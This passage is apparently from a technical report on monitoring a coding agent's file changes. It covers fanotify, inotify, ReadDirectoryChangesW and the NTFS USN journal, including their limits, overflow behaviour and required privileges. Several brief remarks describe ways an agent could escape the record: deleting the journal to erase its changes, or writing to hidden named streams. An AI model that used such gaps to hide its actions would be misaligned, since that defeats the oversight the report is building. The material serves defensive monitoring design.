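Since Linux 5.13, a program without the capability can use a reduced form of fanotify. In *unprivileged fanotify listener*, Goldstein (2021) aimed to give such users the "minimal set and least controversial functionality". The program must use file handles, receives process IDs only for its own changes, and can't remove the limits on its queue and marks. According to the Linux man-pages, it can mark only inodes, so it needs one mark per directory and has the same race as inotify when a new directory is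 created. For recording an agent's session, this reduced form has little advantage over inotify.

The restriction to inode marks is no longer the whole rule. Linux man-pages last revised its description on 17 May 2025. Two days later, the kernel's developers committed a change in which Goldstein (2025), in *fanotify*, allowed mount and filesystem marks inside user namespaces. User namespaces separate capabilities as well as user IDs, so a process can be root inside a container while remaining an ordinary user on the host. The change reached Linux 6.16, and it sets two conditions for these marks:

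1. The process has `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` in the user namespace where it created the notification group.
2. It also has `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` in the user namespace that owns the filesystem.

The second condition rules out the usual arrangement for agents, in which a developer makes a project directory from the host available inside a container. The files stay on the host's filesystem, which belongs to the host's user namespace. Root in the container has no capabilities there, so the call fails with `EPERM`. A kernel test by Goldstein (2025), in *selftests/fs/mount-notify*, checks that a process in a new user namespace can place any type of mark on a tmpfs (a filesystem held in memory) that it mounted there itself, but cannot place a filesystem mark on the original root filesystem.

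A listener inside a container can therefore record a whole workspace with one mark only if the container itself mounted the filesystem that holds the workspace, such as a tmpfs into which the harness copied the project. An ordinary Docker container without a user namespace does not avoid this restriction, because Docker withholds `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` by default.

Running the listener on the host avoids the problem. A filesystem mark covers changes made through any mount, so the listener receives an event for a write to `/work/config.yml` inside the container and can resolve the directory to `/home/ana/project`. The agent also can't stop a listener outside its container or edit the listener's log. This is probably the best arrangement when the person running the agent controls the host, but on most hosted platforms they don't.

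### Filesystems that do not support it

A filesystem mark for create and delete events works only if the filesystem can produce file handles and has a usable fsid. On ext4, the default on many Linux systems, it works. Some other common cases fail:

| Filesystem | Problem | Error |
|---|---|---|
| any filesystem that can't encode file handles | fanotify has nothing to put in the event | `EOPNOTSUPP` |
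| FUSE, a framework for filesystems that run as ordinary programs | it reports an fsid of zero, so fanotify can't tell one such filesystem from another | `ENODEV` |
| Btrfs, in a subvolume | the subvolume's fsid differs from that of the main filesystem | `EXDEV` |

Of these, Btrfs is the most likely to affect a developer's machine. A subvolume is a separately mountable part of a Btrfs filesystem, and Fedora's desktop edition puts `/home` in one by default. An agent workspace there can't have a filesystem mark. Since Linux 6.8, a group can hold inode marks within a single subvolume, so the listener can still mark each directory. FUSE has had a similar exception since the same version. Developers mostly use FUSE through tools such as sshfs, which shows a remote machine's files as a local directory.

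Containers often use the overlayfs filesystem, which combines a read-only image with a writable layer. Its support for file handles depends on the kernel version and mount options, and some of its handles can identify a file but can't be used to open it. Those handles still work with the table of handles and paths, because the listener only compares them. A program can check whether a filesystem can report handles at all by calling `name_to_handle_at` with the flag `AT_HANDLE_FID`, available since Linux 6.5.

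All these failures occur when the listener adds the mark, before the agent has done anything, so the harness can fall back to inotify or refuse to start.

### Filtering the feed down to one workspace

If the workspace shares a filesystem with the rest of the machine, a filesystem mark also reports events in browser caches, system logs and other people's files. The simplest filter is for the listener to look up each event's parent handle in the table of directory handles and keep the event only if that directory is in the workspace.

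Filtering events by parent directory can discard changes to the workspace's files. pnpm hard-links the files in `node_modules` to a store elsewhere in the user's home directory. If the agent changes a file through its name in the store, the event has the store's directory as the parent, so the filter discards it. A listener can catch these changes by also comparing the file's own handle with a list of the workspace's files.

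If the listener writes its log to the marked filesystem, each write produces a new event, which the listener would then log too. It can ignore events with its own process ID, but keeping the log on another filesystem is simpler.

Fanotify's ignore masks reduce the number of events the kernel has to queue, which filtering in the listener doesn't do. An ignore mask specifies which events to suppress for a particular file or directory. With the flag `FAN_MARK_IGNORE_SURV`, a listener can place an ignore mask on `/var/log`, for example, and receive no more events for the files directly inside it. Like other inode marks, the mask doesn't extend to subdirectories, so excluding a tree takes one ignore mark for every directory in it.

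*Volatile fanotify marks* (Goldstein, 2022) describes this problem at Goldstein's employer, which watched an entire filesystem but wanted to exclude everything under a directory called `.private`. Goldstein had considered adding an ignore mask to each directory below it as events arrived, but each mark would have pinned a directory's inode in memory. His proposal became evictable marks, which the kernel may drop together with the inode when memory runs short. Losing an ignore mark is safe because unwanted events simply return until the listener adds it again.

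Ignore masks can hide changes after an agent moves a directory. A mark belongs to an inode and survives a rename within the same mount. If a listener has set an ignore mask on `/home/ana/scratch` and the agent runs `mv /home/ana/scratch project/`, the listener receives an event for the directory's arrival but none for later changes to the files in it. The listener has to remove the ignore mask from every directory that enters the workspace, and a fast agent may make changes before it does. An ignore mask on `/tmp` would also suppress the arrival of `draft.md` in command 6. It therefore seems wiser to use ignore masks only on a few very busy directories and to filter the rest in the listener.

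Giving the workspace its own filesystem makes the filter unnecessary. The harness could mount a disk image at `/home/ana/project`, and the filesystem mark would then cover only the workspace. However, `mv draft.md /tmp/` would then always cross filesystems, so `mv` would copy the file and delete the original, and the mark would not cover the copy.

A filesystem mark has occasionally affected other programs too. Goldstein's *fsnotify* reproduces a bug report in which a user placed a filesystem mark on `/boot` and found that `tail -f`, which prints new lines as a program appends them to a file, stopped showing anything until the fanotify listener exited. `tail` relies on inotify, and the kernel was sending its event with an unexpected filename. The fix went into Linux 6.13. On an affected kernel, recording an agent's session this way could have stopped the user from following a log file in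 another window.

### Proposals for watching a subtree

A mark that covered a directory and everything below it would suit an agent workspace better than any existing scope. Windows can notify programs of changes within a subtree. LWN reported that when a developer asked at a 2022 summit whether fanotify could do the same, Goldstein replied that everyone wants this but it isn't trivial, and that several attempts had been made.

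Song Liu, an engineer at Meta, made a further attempt in 2024. He proposed an in-kernel filter written in BPF, a system for loading small, safety-checked programs into a running kernel. The listener would mark the whole filesystem, and the filter would pass on only events from below a chosen directory. His test program (Liu, 2024, *selftests/bpf*) did this for a directory in `/tmp`, but he noted that it didn't handle directories moving into or out of the subtree, or mounts inside it. Both cases would matter when recording an agent's changes. In a message quoted by Goldstein (2024, *selftests/bpf*), Alexei Starovoitov, another kernel developer, asked why fanotify shouldn't simply have a flag for filtering by subdirectory.

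By early 2025, Liu himself doubted the approach. In *fanotify filter*, a proposal for that year's summit, he explained that one filesystem mark with a filter scales badly when there are many rules for the same filesystem. With ten agents in ten workspaces, for example, the kernel would have to check every change on the filesystem against ten directories. He preferred to mark each directory and have new directories inherit their parent's marks. If the kernel copied the marks as part of `mkdir`, no file could appear in `gen` before it was marked, which would remove the new-directory race without a filesystem-wide feed. He had not settled on a way to manage the inherited marks.

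Liu's filter had "not landed yet" when he presented *BPFize Your Kernel Subsystem* (2025) at a conference later that year. He gave several reasons: checking whether a file lies below a directory was not much faster than with existing methods, keeping a reference to the top directory might prevent an administrator from unmounting the filesystem, and security tools built on BPF already served most of the intended users. The changelog for the kernel's notification code has no entry between late January and early August 2026 that adds a subtree mark.

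## What does the Windows change journal record?

The USN change journal records which file or directory changed, when it changed and the kinds of change. It covers a whole volume, and NTFS writes it to disk whether or not a listener is running, so a harness could read it after the agent has finished. But each record identifies the file's location only by a number for its parent directory, so the harness has to work out the full path. Reading the journal also normally requires administrator rights.

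Windows has a live notification call as well, `ReadDirectoryChangesW`, which works more like inotify and doesn't need those rights.

### Live notifications with ReadDirectoryChangesW

A program opens a directory and passes the handle to `ReadDirectoryChangesW`, along with a buffer and a filter for the kinds of change to report. According to Microsoft's *ReadDirectoryChangesW function (winbase.h)*, the call covers the whole tree below the directory if `bWatchSubtree` is true. One handle then covers an agent's workspace, including directories the agent creates later, and the program needs only the right to list the top directory. Linux developers have been trying to add the same subtree scope to fanotify.

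Like the Linux interfaces, the call works only while a program is using it. Windows collects changes in a memory buffer that belongs to the directory handle, and if the buffer overflows, Windows discards its contents.

The call also reports less about each change than its name suggests. Raymond Chen (2026), in *When ReadDirectoryChangesW reports that a deletion occurred, how can I learn more about the deleted thing?*, explains that it is meant to keep a cached directory listing up to date. A write to a file shows up only as a change in the file's size or last write time. Windows detects those changes only when it writes the file to disk, and caching can delay that write. According to Microsoft's *ReadDirectoryChangesW reads directory changes, but what if the directory doesn’t change?* (2011), some changes to a file don't alter its directory at all.

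For a deletion, the program receives only a name. After `rm -r old`, the notifications would show that `old\v1.py` and `old` had disappeared, but not which of them was a directory. Chen suggests checking the cached listing, but this fails if the agent creates and deletes a file before the program can look at it. The newer `ReadDirectoryChangesExW` avoids the problem by including the item's attributes and size in the notification. It requires Windows 10 version 1709 or later and works only on NTFS, according to Microsoft's *ReadDirectoryChangesExW function (winbase.h)*.

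### One stream per volume

Each volume has a single journal, a stream to which NTFS appends new records. A record's USN is its offset from the beginning of the stream, so USNs increase by roughly the length of each record rather than by one.

The journal is stored on drive C in the stream `C:\$Extend\$UsnJrnl:$J`, according to Binalyze's *USN Journal*, the documentation of a forensic tool. When NTFS trims old records, it frees their disk space but leaves a hole at the front of the stream, and the remaining records keep their offsets. The tool's sample journal takes up 32 MB. Barré reports in *Reading USN Journal with .NET* that the default size on the system drive is about the same.

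Windows may not create a change journal for a volume at startup, according to Microsoft's *Creating, Modifying, and Deleting a Change Journal*. If it doesn't, an administrator has to create one or start a service that needs one. A harness should check for a journal before the agent's first command, because a journal created later won't contain the changes the agent has already made.

Each volume has its own journal, so the move in command 6 of the test script may be recorded across two journals. If the project is on drive D and the agent moves `draft.md` to a temporary directory on drive C, the journal for D shows a deletion and the journal for C shows a new file. The journal is even less useful for agents that run inside the Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL 2), which keeps its Linux files in one large disk image. The journal records only changes to that image.

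### The fields of a record

Microsoft's *USN_RECORD_V2* describes the most common form of record. The right-hand column shows plausible values for command 4, which truncates `notes.md`:

| Field | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `RecordLength` | length of the record in bytes | 80 |
| `MajorVersion`, `MinorVersion` | version of the record format | 2, 0 |
| `FileReferenceNumber` | number that identifies the file | 407 |
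| `ParentFileReferenceNumber` | number that identifies its directory | 311 |
| `Usn` | position of the record in the journal | 81,264,640 |
| `TimeStamp` | time at which NTFS logged the change | 14:05:09 |
| `Reason` | reason flags | `0x00000004`, truncation |
| `SourceInfo` | flags about the source of the change | 0 |
| `SecurityId` | index of the file's security settings | 1,203 |
| `FileAttributes` | read-only, hidden, directory and so on | archive |
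| `FileNameLength`, `FileNameOffset` | length and position of the name | 16, 60 |
| `FileName` | the name, without a path | `notes.md` |

Real reference numbers are much longer. A file reference number is roughly equivalent to an inode number on Linux. If an agent deletes a file and creates another with the same name, the new file gets a different reference number, as Barré notes, so a listener can tell it isn't the original.

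Each record in the Windows change journal has a timestamp, unlike inotify and fanotify events. A harness that logs when each command starts and ends can use the timestamps to match changes to commands, although another program may have changed files while a command was running.

A change journal record has no field for the process or user that made the change. Its `SecurityId` field belongs to the file, though it is easy to misread as the account that made the change. Microsoft describes it as an index internal to the filesystem's storage and tells programs to ignore it.

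`SourceInfo` comes closest to saying where a change came from, but it covers only a few special cases. NtDoc's *USN_RECORD_V3*, on a site that republishes Microsoft's reference pages, lists four flags:

- The operating system moved data without changing it from the user's point of view.
- A program added private data to a file, as a virus scanner does when it stores a checksum.
- A replication service made a file match another server's copy.
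- A program made a local file match its copy in the cloud.

The last flag could help if the workspace is in a cloud-synchronised folder, since it distinguishes files that arrived from another computer from files changed on this one. But the program making the change has to set the flag, and ordinary shell commands don't set any.

### How reason flags accumulate

NtDoc lists 23 reason flags. These matter most for an agent's changes:

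| Flag (without the prefix `USN_REASON_`) | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `DATA_OVERWRITE` | `0x00000001` | a program overwrote existing data |
| `DATA_EXTEND` | `0x00000002` | the file grew |
| `DATA_TRUNCATION` | `0x00000004` | a program truncated the file |
| `FILE_CREATE` | `0x00000100` | new file or directory |
| `FILE_DELETE` | `0x00000200` | deleted file or directory |
| `SECURITY_CHANGE` | `0x00000800` | access rights changed |
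| `RENAME_OLD_NAME`, `RENAME_NEW_NAME` | `0x00001000`, `0x00002000` | the record contains the old or the new name |
| `BASIC_INFO_CHANGE` | `0x00008000` | attributes or timestamps changed |
| `HARD_LINK_CHANGE` | `0x00010000` | a program added or removed a hard link |
| `CLOSE` | `0x80000000` | the last program using the file closed it |

Other flags mark changes to a file's compression, encryption and named data streams, which are extra data that NTFS can attach to it. A directory listing doesn't normally show named streams, so an agent that wrote text into one would leave little trace apart from the journal record.

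NTFS doesn't write one record per operation. While any program has a file open, NTFS keeps a set of the flags that apply so far, and it adds a record only when a new flag joins the set. Microsoft illustrates this with a program that performs six operations on a file. The values in the last column are the sums of the flags:

| Step | Operation | Flags in the new record | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | write | overwrite | `0x00000001` |
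| 2 | set the timestamp | overwrite, basic info | `0x00008001` |
| 3 | write | no new record | |
| 4 | truncate | overwrite, basic info, truncation | `0x00008005` |
| 5 | write | no new record | |
| 6 | close | overwrite, basic info, truncation, close | `0x80008005` |

The second and third writes add no records because the overwrite flag is already in the set. Six operations therefore produce four records, and the journal would look the same if the program had written to the file only once. (The third write presumably stays within what is left of the file after the truncation. If it made the file longer, NTFS would add the extend flag, and with it a fifth record.)

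A listener can compare each record with the previous one to tell that the first write came before the timestamp change, which came before the truncation. The closing record alone does not show this order.

The order can matter a great deal. If an agent runs `echo done > notes.md`, the shell empties the file and then writes one word to it. A program that appends a word to a file and then empties it would normally produce the same closing record:

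| Order of operations | First record | Second record | Closing record |
|---|---|---|---|
| truncate, then extend | `0x00000004` | `0x00000006` | `0x80000006` |
| extend, then truncate | `0x00000002` | `0x00000006` | `0x80000006` |

One of these files now contains a word and the other is empty. A listener that keeps all three records can tell them apart.

After the last close, NTFS clears the set, and the next change starts a new series. If the computer crashes while a file is open, Windows writes the missing closing record when it next mounts the volume, according to Microsoft's *READ_USN_JOURNAL_DATA_V1 structure*.

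A listener can use a closing record to learn when a program has finished with a file, which `ReadDirectoryChangesW` doesn't report. In a comment on Chen's post, the programmer Igor Levicki complained that Windows still has no notification for this, so programs must repeatedly check whether new files are complete. The journal provides this information, but only to programs with the rights to read it.

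The journal can miss an agent's change to a file that another process holds open. Suppose a development server opens `server.log` in the morning and appends to it all day. The first append produces a record with the extend flag, and later appends produce none. If an agent appends a line at 14:05, NTFS adds no record, because the extend flag is still set. A harness that noted the journal's position at 14:00 and reads from there at 14:30 will find nothing about `server.log`. The file appears only when the server closes it. Microsoft doesn't describe this case, but it follows from the documented rule. A harness can guard against it by also comparing the sizes and write times of the workspace's files before and after the session.

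### From a parent reference to a path

To turn a record into a path, a listener needs a table of the volume's directories. It can build one with the control code `FSCTL_ENUM_USN_DATA`, which lists the files and directories on a volume. NtDoc's *FSCTL_ENUM_USN_DATA* explains that the program starts from reference number zero and repeats the call, and that each reply contains the starting point for the next one. For a project in `C:\dev\project`, part of the table might look like this:

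| Reference number | Parent | Name |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | the root of drive C |
| 310 | 5 | `dev` |
| 311 | 310 | `project` |
| 402 | 311 | `old` |
| 403 | 402 | `v1.py` |

When the agent runs `rm -r old`, the record for the file has the name `v1.py` and the parent 402. The listener looks up 402 and finds `old`, whose parent is 311. It continues upward until it reaches the root, then joins the names to get `C:\dev\project\old\v1.py`.

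As with fanotify's directory handles, the listener has to build the table before the agent starts and then apply the records to it in order. Renaming a directory changes only one entry, because the files inside still refer to the directory by the same number. A table built after the session has no entry for 402, because the agent has deleted `old`, and it gives the wrong path for files that changed before their directory was renamed.

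If nobody built a table in advance, the listener can rebuild one by starting from the present state of the volume and working backwards from the newest record. For each rename it restores the old name, and for each deletion it puts the missing entry back. The deletion record for `old` contains the number 402, the name `old` and the parent 311, which the listener needs to place `v1.py`. This method is only a fallback because it requires the journal to still contain every relevant record.

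Each record holds only one name and one parent directory. For hard-linked files, the listener therefore needs the same safeguard as with fanotify, and should also check the file's own reference number against a list of the workspace's files.

### How a listener reads the journal

Microsoft's *Walking a Buffer of Change Journal Records* includes a short sample program. Adapted to an agent's session, the procedure is as follows:

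1. The listener opens the volume by passing the name `\\.\C:` to the Windows function `CreateFile`.
2. It sends the volume the control code `FSCTL_QUERY_USN_JOURNAL`. The reply includes the journal's identifier, the first USN that is still readable and the next USN that NTFS will assign.
3. It stores the identifier and the next USN, and can then exit while the agent works.
4. After the session, the listener opens the volume again and repeats the query. The new value for the next USN marks the end of the session.
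5. It sends `FSCTL_READ_USN_JOURNAL` with the stored identifier and the stored USN as the starting point. Windows fills a buffer with records, preceded by the USN at which the next read should start.
6. It repeats the read from that USN until it reaches the end of the session.

The listener needs the identifier because a USN is meaningful only within its own journal. If an administrator deletes the journal and creates a new one, USNs start again from zero, according to Microsoft's *Using the Change Journal Identifier*, and the new journal gets a new identifier. A read with the old identifier then fails, so an agent with administrator rights could erase the records of its changes by deleting the journal, but couldn't easily hide the deletion. NTFS also issues a new identifier when existing records may be unreliable, for example when someone moves a removable drive between computers with different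 versions of NTFS.

The read fails with a different error, `ERROR_JOURNAL_ENTRY_DELETED`, if NTFS has already trimmed the record at the starting position. Either error means that the harness's record of the session is incomplete.

The read request has a mask that selects records by reason flag and a setting, `ReturnOnlyOnClose`, that limits the results to closing records. That limit suits a backup program, which needs only a list of files to copy. For an agent's session, it discards the order of changes within each file, so a listener should leave it off.

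A listener can also have its read request wait for new data, so it can copy records to its own log while the agent is still working. If the listener crashes, it can resume from the last USN it saved, which an inotify or fanotify listener can't do.

### Access rights

The need for administrator rights is the main obstacle to using the journal in a coding agent. Microsoft says a program must run as a member of the Administrators group to perform any journal operation, including querying the journal's identifier.

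| Step | What it requires |
|---|---|
| open the volume | read and write access to the volume in Microsoft's sample |
| query the journal | membership of Administrators |
| read records | membership of Administrators |
| list the volume's files for the path table | membership of Administrators |
| create, resize or delete the journal | membership of Administrators |
| use `ReadDirectoryChangesW` instead | the right to list the directory |

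It seems possible to read the journal without these rights. Barré, who wrote a .NET library for the journal, describes an unprivileged mode that lets a program read the journal but not change it, and warns that file names may not be available in this mode. Microsoft's *Change Journal Operations* lists six control codes, none of them for an unprivileged read, so a vendor would be relying on something that Microsoft's main documentation leaves out.

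Records without names could still be useful. An ordinary program can look up the reference number of any file it can open, so the harness can store the name and number of every file in the workspace before the session. If `notes.md` has the number 407, a nameless record with that number refers to `notes.md`. For a new file, the harness can search the workspace afterwards for the matching number. Files the agent both created and deleted during the session would appear only as numbers.

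The more dependable arrangement is a small system service that runs with administrator rights and reads the journal for the harness. Levicki had objected that software can't read the journal on locked-down machines, where it runs under a limited account. Another commenter, Harry Johnston, suggested such a service in reply and conceded that it wouldn't fit every case. Some company laptops may not allow one, but on a developer's own machine the service needs administrator approval only once, at installation. The service should pass on only records about the workspace, because the journal also contains the names of other users' files.

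### Record versions 2, 3 and 4

Windows has three current formats for journal records:

| Version | Reference numbers | Content | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 bits | all the fields described above | NTFS |
| 3 | 128 bits | the same fields | ReFS, and NTFS with range tracking |
| 4 | 128 bits | changed byte ranges | NTFS with range tracking |

Version 3 of the journal's record format exists because Microsoft's newer Resilient File System (ReFS) uses longer file identifiers. Since Windows 8, programs reading the journal can specify in their read requests which versions they can handle.

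The journal probably works on ReFS as well as NTFS, although Microsoft's pages are inconsistent. The page with the sample program allows either ReFS or NTFS 3.0 and later, while NtDoc's *FSCTL_READ_USN_JOURNAL* reproduces a page that requires NTFS. ReFS support is more likely because, according to Microsoft's *READ_USN_JOURNAL_DATA_V0 structure (winioctl.h)*, Windows Server 2012 introduced a new form of the read request to support ReFS identifiers. Developers may well have ReFS volumes, because Microsoft's Dev Drive, a type of volume for source code, uses ReFS. Windows does not support reading the journal over an SMB 3.0 network share, so the listener for a workspace on a file server has to run on that server.

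Version 4 adds range tracking, which records the parts of a file that changed. Microsoft's *USN_RECORD_EXTENT structure (winioctl.h)* defines each range as an offset and a length in bytes, without the old or new data. A version 4 record also has no name, timestamp or attributes. According to Microsoft's *USN_RECORD_V4 structure (winioctl.h)*, a version 3 record containing those fields always follows when the file is closed.

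Range tracking is off by default, although other Windows components may turn it on. Once it is on, an administrator can turn it off only by deleting the journal. According to Microsoft's *FSCTL_USN_TRACK_MODIFIED_RANGES IOCTL (winioctl.h)*, it requires Windows 8.1 or Windows Server 2012 R2 or later, and a volume with NTFS 3.0 or later. Microsoft introduced it as an NTFS feature, and its pages on range tracking don't mention ReFS.

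Two settings control the level of detail. The chunk size is the smallest unit that NTFS tracks. Microsoft's *USN_TRACK_MODIFIED_RANGES structure (winioctl.h)* explains that changing a single byte marks the whole chunk as modified. The file size threshold excludes smaller files.

Suppose the chunk size is 16,384 bytes and the threshold is 1 MB. An agent changes one byte at position 20,000,000 of a 50 MB database. If chunks start at multiples of their size, the record gives the offset 19,988,480 and the length 16,384. A backup program can then copy 16 kB instead of 50 MB.

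Range tracking does little for the text files that coding agents mostly edit. Most source files are smaller than one chunk, so even with a lower threshold the record would only mark the whole file as changed. Command 3 uses `sed -i`, which replaces the original with a new file, so the ranges would describe the new file rather than the two digits that changed. Range tracking could save work on large files that a program changes in place, because a harness with a baseline copy from before the session needs to compare or restore only the listed chunks.

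## Which changes do the feeds miss?

A feed can miss a change because the operating system discarded the event for lack of room, or because it never generated one, as the program changed the file in a way the feed doesn't cover. Discarded events usually leave some sign that the record is incomplete, but a change that produced no event leaves none, as with the files that inotify misses in a new directory.

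### Queue limits on Linux

inotify and fanotify both cap the number of events waiting in a listener's queue. For inotify the usual limit is 16,384, the default that davidsarah (2011) found on their own system and reported in *Magic Folder on Linux*. An administrator can change it in `/proc/sys/fs/inotify/max_queued_events`. fanotify had the same number fixed in the kernel until Linux 5.13, which added a similar setting, according to Linux man-pages. The kernel reads these settings when a listener creates its queue, so raising the limit doesn't help a listener that is already running.

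When the queue is full, the kernel drops further events and adds an overflow event, `IN_Q_OVERFLOW` or `FAN_Q_OVERFLOW`. The overflow event doesn't record the paths, number or types of the dropped events. Its position in the queue shows roughly when the loss began, but no event marks when it ended.

Losing an event can also make later entries in the record missing or wrong. If the kernel drops the event for a new directory, an inotify listener won't watch that directory and will miss every later change in it. If the kernel drops the event for a directory's rename, the listener will record later changes there under the old name.

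Programs can easily overlook the overflow event. One of the example programs in the fanotify manual skips it, with the comment "Here, we simply ignore queue overflow", and a programmer who starts from that example will do the same. Libraries can also hide the event. Magic Folder, the subject of davidsarah's report, was a feature of the Tahoe-LAFS storage system that uploaded changed files from a local directory. Its developers had considered rescanning the directory after an overflow, but in 2016 one of them noted that Twisted, the Python library they used to read inotify, didn't pass the overflow event on. They closed the report without a fix because Magic Folder by then had a periodic upload that would eventually find any missed file.

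### Deleting 40,000 files

If an agent runs `rm -rf node_modules` on a folder with 40,000 files in 5,000 directories, the number of events depends on the interface and the mask.

Deleting a file in a watched directory produces one inotify event, `IN_DELETE`. According to Linux man-pages, deleting a watched directory produces three: `IN_DELETE` on the parent's watch, and `IN_DELETE_SELF` and `IN_IGNORED` on the directory's own watch. `rm` also opens and closes each directory to list it, and if the mask includes open and close events, each one appears on both the directory's watch and its parent's.

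With a fanotify filesystem mark, each deletion produces one `FAN_DELETE` event. Removing a name also changes the file's link count, which inotify reports as an attribute change if the file has its own watch. A filesystem mark covers every file, so each deletion probably also produces a `FAN_ATTRIB` event.

| Interface and mask | Events per file | Events per directory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| inotify, changes only | 1 | 3 | 55,000 |
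| inotify, with opening and closing | 1 | 7 | 75,000 |
| fanotify, deletions only | 1 | 1 | 45,000 |
| fanotify, with attribute changes | 2 | 1 | 85,000 |

Merging won't shorten the queue much, because consecutive events mostly concern different files. All four totals are well above the queue's limit of 16,384 events, so whether the queue overflows depends on how fast the listener reads.

Let *N* be the number of events, *a* the number arriving per second, *r* the number the listener reads per second and *Q* the queue's limit. If both rates are steady and *a* is greater than *r*:

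```
time until the queue is full  =  Q / (a - r)
events lost                   =  N - Q - r × N / a     (none if this is negative)
```

The 55,000 inotify events overflow the queue if the listener reads them at less than about 70% of the rate at which they arrive. The table below assumes that 50,000 events arrive per second, so the whole deletion takes 1.1 seconds.

| Events the listener reads per second | Time until the queue is full | Events lost |
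|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.33 s | 37,500 |
| 10,000 | 0.41 s | 27,600 |
| 25,000 | 0.66 s | 11,100 |
| 40,000 | does not fill up | 0 |

The arrival rate is a guess for a fast local disk, but it has some support. Paul, Chard and colleagues (2019), in *FSMonitor*, ran a file benchmark at about 24,000 operations per second on a small cluster.

A listener that takes a millisecond to handle each event, perhaps to look up a path, write to a database or copy a file, can read only 1,000 events per second. The usual remedy is to have one thread do nothing but move events from the kernel's queue into the program's memory, and to do everything else in another thread. Magic Folder worked roughly this way, which is partly why davidsarah thought an overflow unlikely.

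After the queue overflows, the record continues with gaps, because a new event gets in only when the listener has just removed an old one. At 10,000 reads per second, about one in five of the remaining events still gets through, so the record contains scattered deletions from all over the tree. Anyone who overlooked the overflow event might conclude that the agent had deleted about half of `node_modules`.

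### Removing the limit

A fanotify listener can create its group with the flag `FAN_UNLIMITED_QUEUE`, which stops the kernel from dropping events when the queue gets long. The flag requires `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, which the listener already needs to mark a filesystem.

Queued events take up kernel memory. If each one takes 200 bytes for its handles, name and bookkeeping, the largest total in the first table is 17 MB, which any developer's machine can spare. A listener that hangs is more dangerous, because at 50,000 events per second the queue would then grow by 10 MB each second, or 600 MB per minute. A filesystem mark also collects events from every program on the filesystem, not only from the agent.

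inotify has no such flag, but an administrator can raise its limit. A limit of 200,000 would hold all the events from this deletion even if the listener read none of them until the end. For an agent's session, a high fixed limit seems better than an unlimited queue, since a hung listener then costs the user a gap in the record and not the machine's memory.

### Measured event rates

Paul and colleagues built FSMonitor to give programs one common feed from different operating systems and storage systems. To test it on ordinary machines, they ran a Python script that created, modified and deleted a single file in an endless loop. They compared the number of events the script generated with the number that FSMonitor and an existing tool reported, averaging three runs:

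| System | Generated per second | Reported by the existing tool | Reported by FSMonitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu 16.04 | 4,007 | 3,997 (inotifywait) | 3,985 |
| CentOS 7.4 | 3,894 | 3,878 (inotifywait) | 3,875 |
| macOS 10.13 | 4,503 | 3,004 (FSWatch) | 4,467 |

On Linux, inotifywait, a command-line tool that prints inotify events, left less than half a percent of events unreported. Those events weren't necessarily lost. A backlog that grows by 10 events per second takes about 27 minutes to fill a queue of 16,384, so in a shorter run they could still have been in the queue. FSWatch on the Mac left a third unreported, and the figures don't show whether it lost those events, merged them or reported them late.

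The test also puts less load on the reader than an agent can. The script touched only one file in one directory and could not generate events any faster. The results show that a simple inotify reader can handle about 4,000 events per second, but the test did not reach the point where it would start to fail.

The team's tests on Lustre, a distributed filesystem for supercomputers, better show the effect of a slow listener. Each record in Lustre's changelog identifies a file by number, much as fanotify uses handles. On one server of an 897 TB system, the script generated 9,593 events per second. FSMonitor reported 8,162 per second when it looked up the path for every event, and 9,487 when it kept recent paths in a cache. The changelog kept the remaining events until FSMonitor was ready, so they were only delayed. With inotify or fanotify, the same slowness would fill the queue. A listener on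 a workspace needs a table of paths in memory anyway, and that table avoids most of these lookups.

FSMonitor received some deletion events but could not report the deleted file's path. If both the file and its parent directory were gone when FSMonitor looked up the path, it reported `ParentDirectoryRemoved` instead. `rm -r` would often trigger this.

*Icicle* (Pan, Chard and colleagues, 2026) reports 4 to 100 times FSMonitor's throughput on Lustre. The software maintains a searchable index of files, so it merges events and cancels those that don't affect the final state. This suits an index, but a record of an agent's session should keep the cancelled events, since they would include a script that the agent wrote, ran and deleted.

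### How the Windows journal loses records

The USN journal has a maximum size, which Microsoft describes as a target, and NTFS deletes the oldest records to stay near it. At certain checkpoints, NTFS checks whether the journal exceeds the maximum by more than a second setting, the allocation delta. If it does, NTFS frees space at the beginning of the journal in units of the delta.

In harryray2's forum thread *Maximum and allocation delta size*, the developer of Everything, a file search program that reads the journal, gives the typical Windows 10 defaults as 32 MB for the maximum and 4 MB for the delta. (The developer also says that the journal never exceeds its maximum, which contradicts Microsoft's description.)

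A 32 MB journal covers less time on a busier volume. A record for a file with a 12-letter name takes 88 bytes, so the journal holds about 381,000 of them.

| Average records per second on the volume | Period the journal covers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 days |
| 10 | 10.6 hours |
| 100 | 64 minutes |
| 1,000 | 6.4 minutes |

An agent can fill the journal by itself. Suppose it installs the same 40,000 files in 5,000 directories. Each file needs about three records, for creation, growth and closing, and each directory needs about two. At 88 bytes per record, the installation adds 11.4 MB. Deleting everything, at one record per object, adds another 4 MB. A 32 MB journal therefore holds about two rounds of installing and deleting. If the agent does a third round while trying to fix a broken dependency, the journal loses the records from the start of the session.

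A larger journal takes little disk space and lowers the risk of losing records. Microsoft's backup product, Data Protection Manager 2010, set aside 300 MB per volume, according to Microsoft's *How to Modify Allocated Space for a Change Journal*. On the same assumptions, 300 MB is enough for about 20 rounds.

A listener can detect the loss before it reads any records, from the reply to its query about the journal. Besides checking the identifier, it should compare its stored USN with two values in the reply:

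- `FirstUsn` is the first record that a program can still read, according to Microsoft's *USN_JOURNAL_DATA_V1 structure*. If the stored USN is lower, NTFS has trimmed part of the session.
- `LowestValidUsn` is the point from which the journal has reported all changes, as *The USN_JOURNAL_DATA Structure* explains. The stored USN should not be lower than this either. When NTFS gives an existing journal a new identifier, Microsoft explains, the USNs continue from their current value and don't restart at zero. An old USN can therefore look plausible although the records around it are unreliable.

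Because a USN is a position in bytes, the listener can also estimate how much it has lost. If it stored a USN of 81,264,640 before the agent started and `FirstUsn` is now 83,886,080, it has lost 2,621,440 bytes, or about 30,000 records of 88 bytes. The lost records would include other programs' changes, but this estimate is still more useful than what a Linux overflow event provides.

While NTFS deletes a journal, it resets the USN stored with every file on the volume to zero, and attempts to read the journal fail with `ERROR_JOURNAL_DELETE_IN_PROGRESS`. The deletion continues after a restart if it hasn't finished. A harness that gets this error should treat the session's records as lost.

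### When a notification buffer overflows

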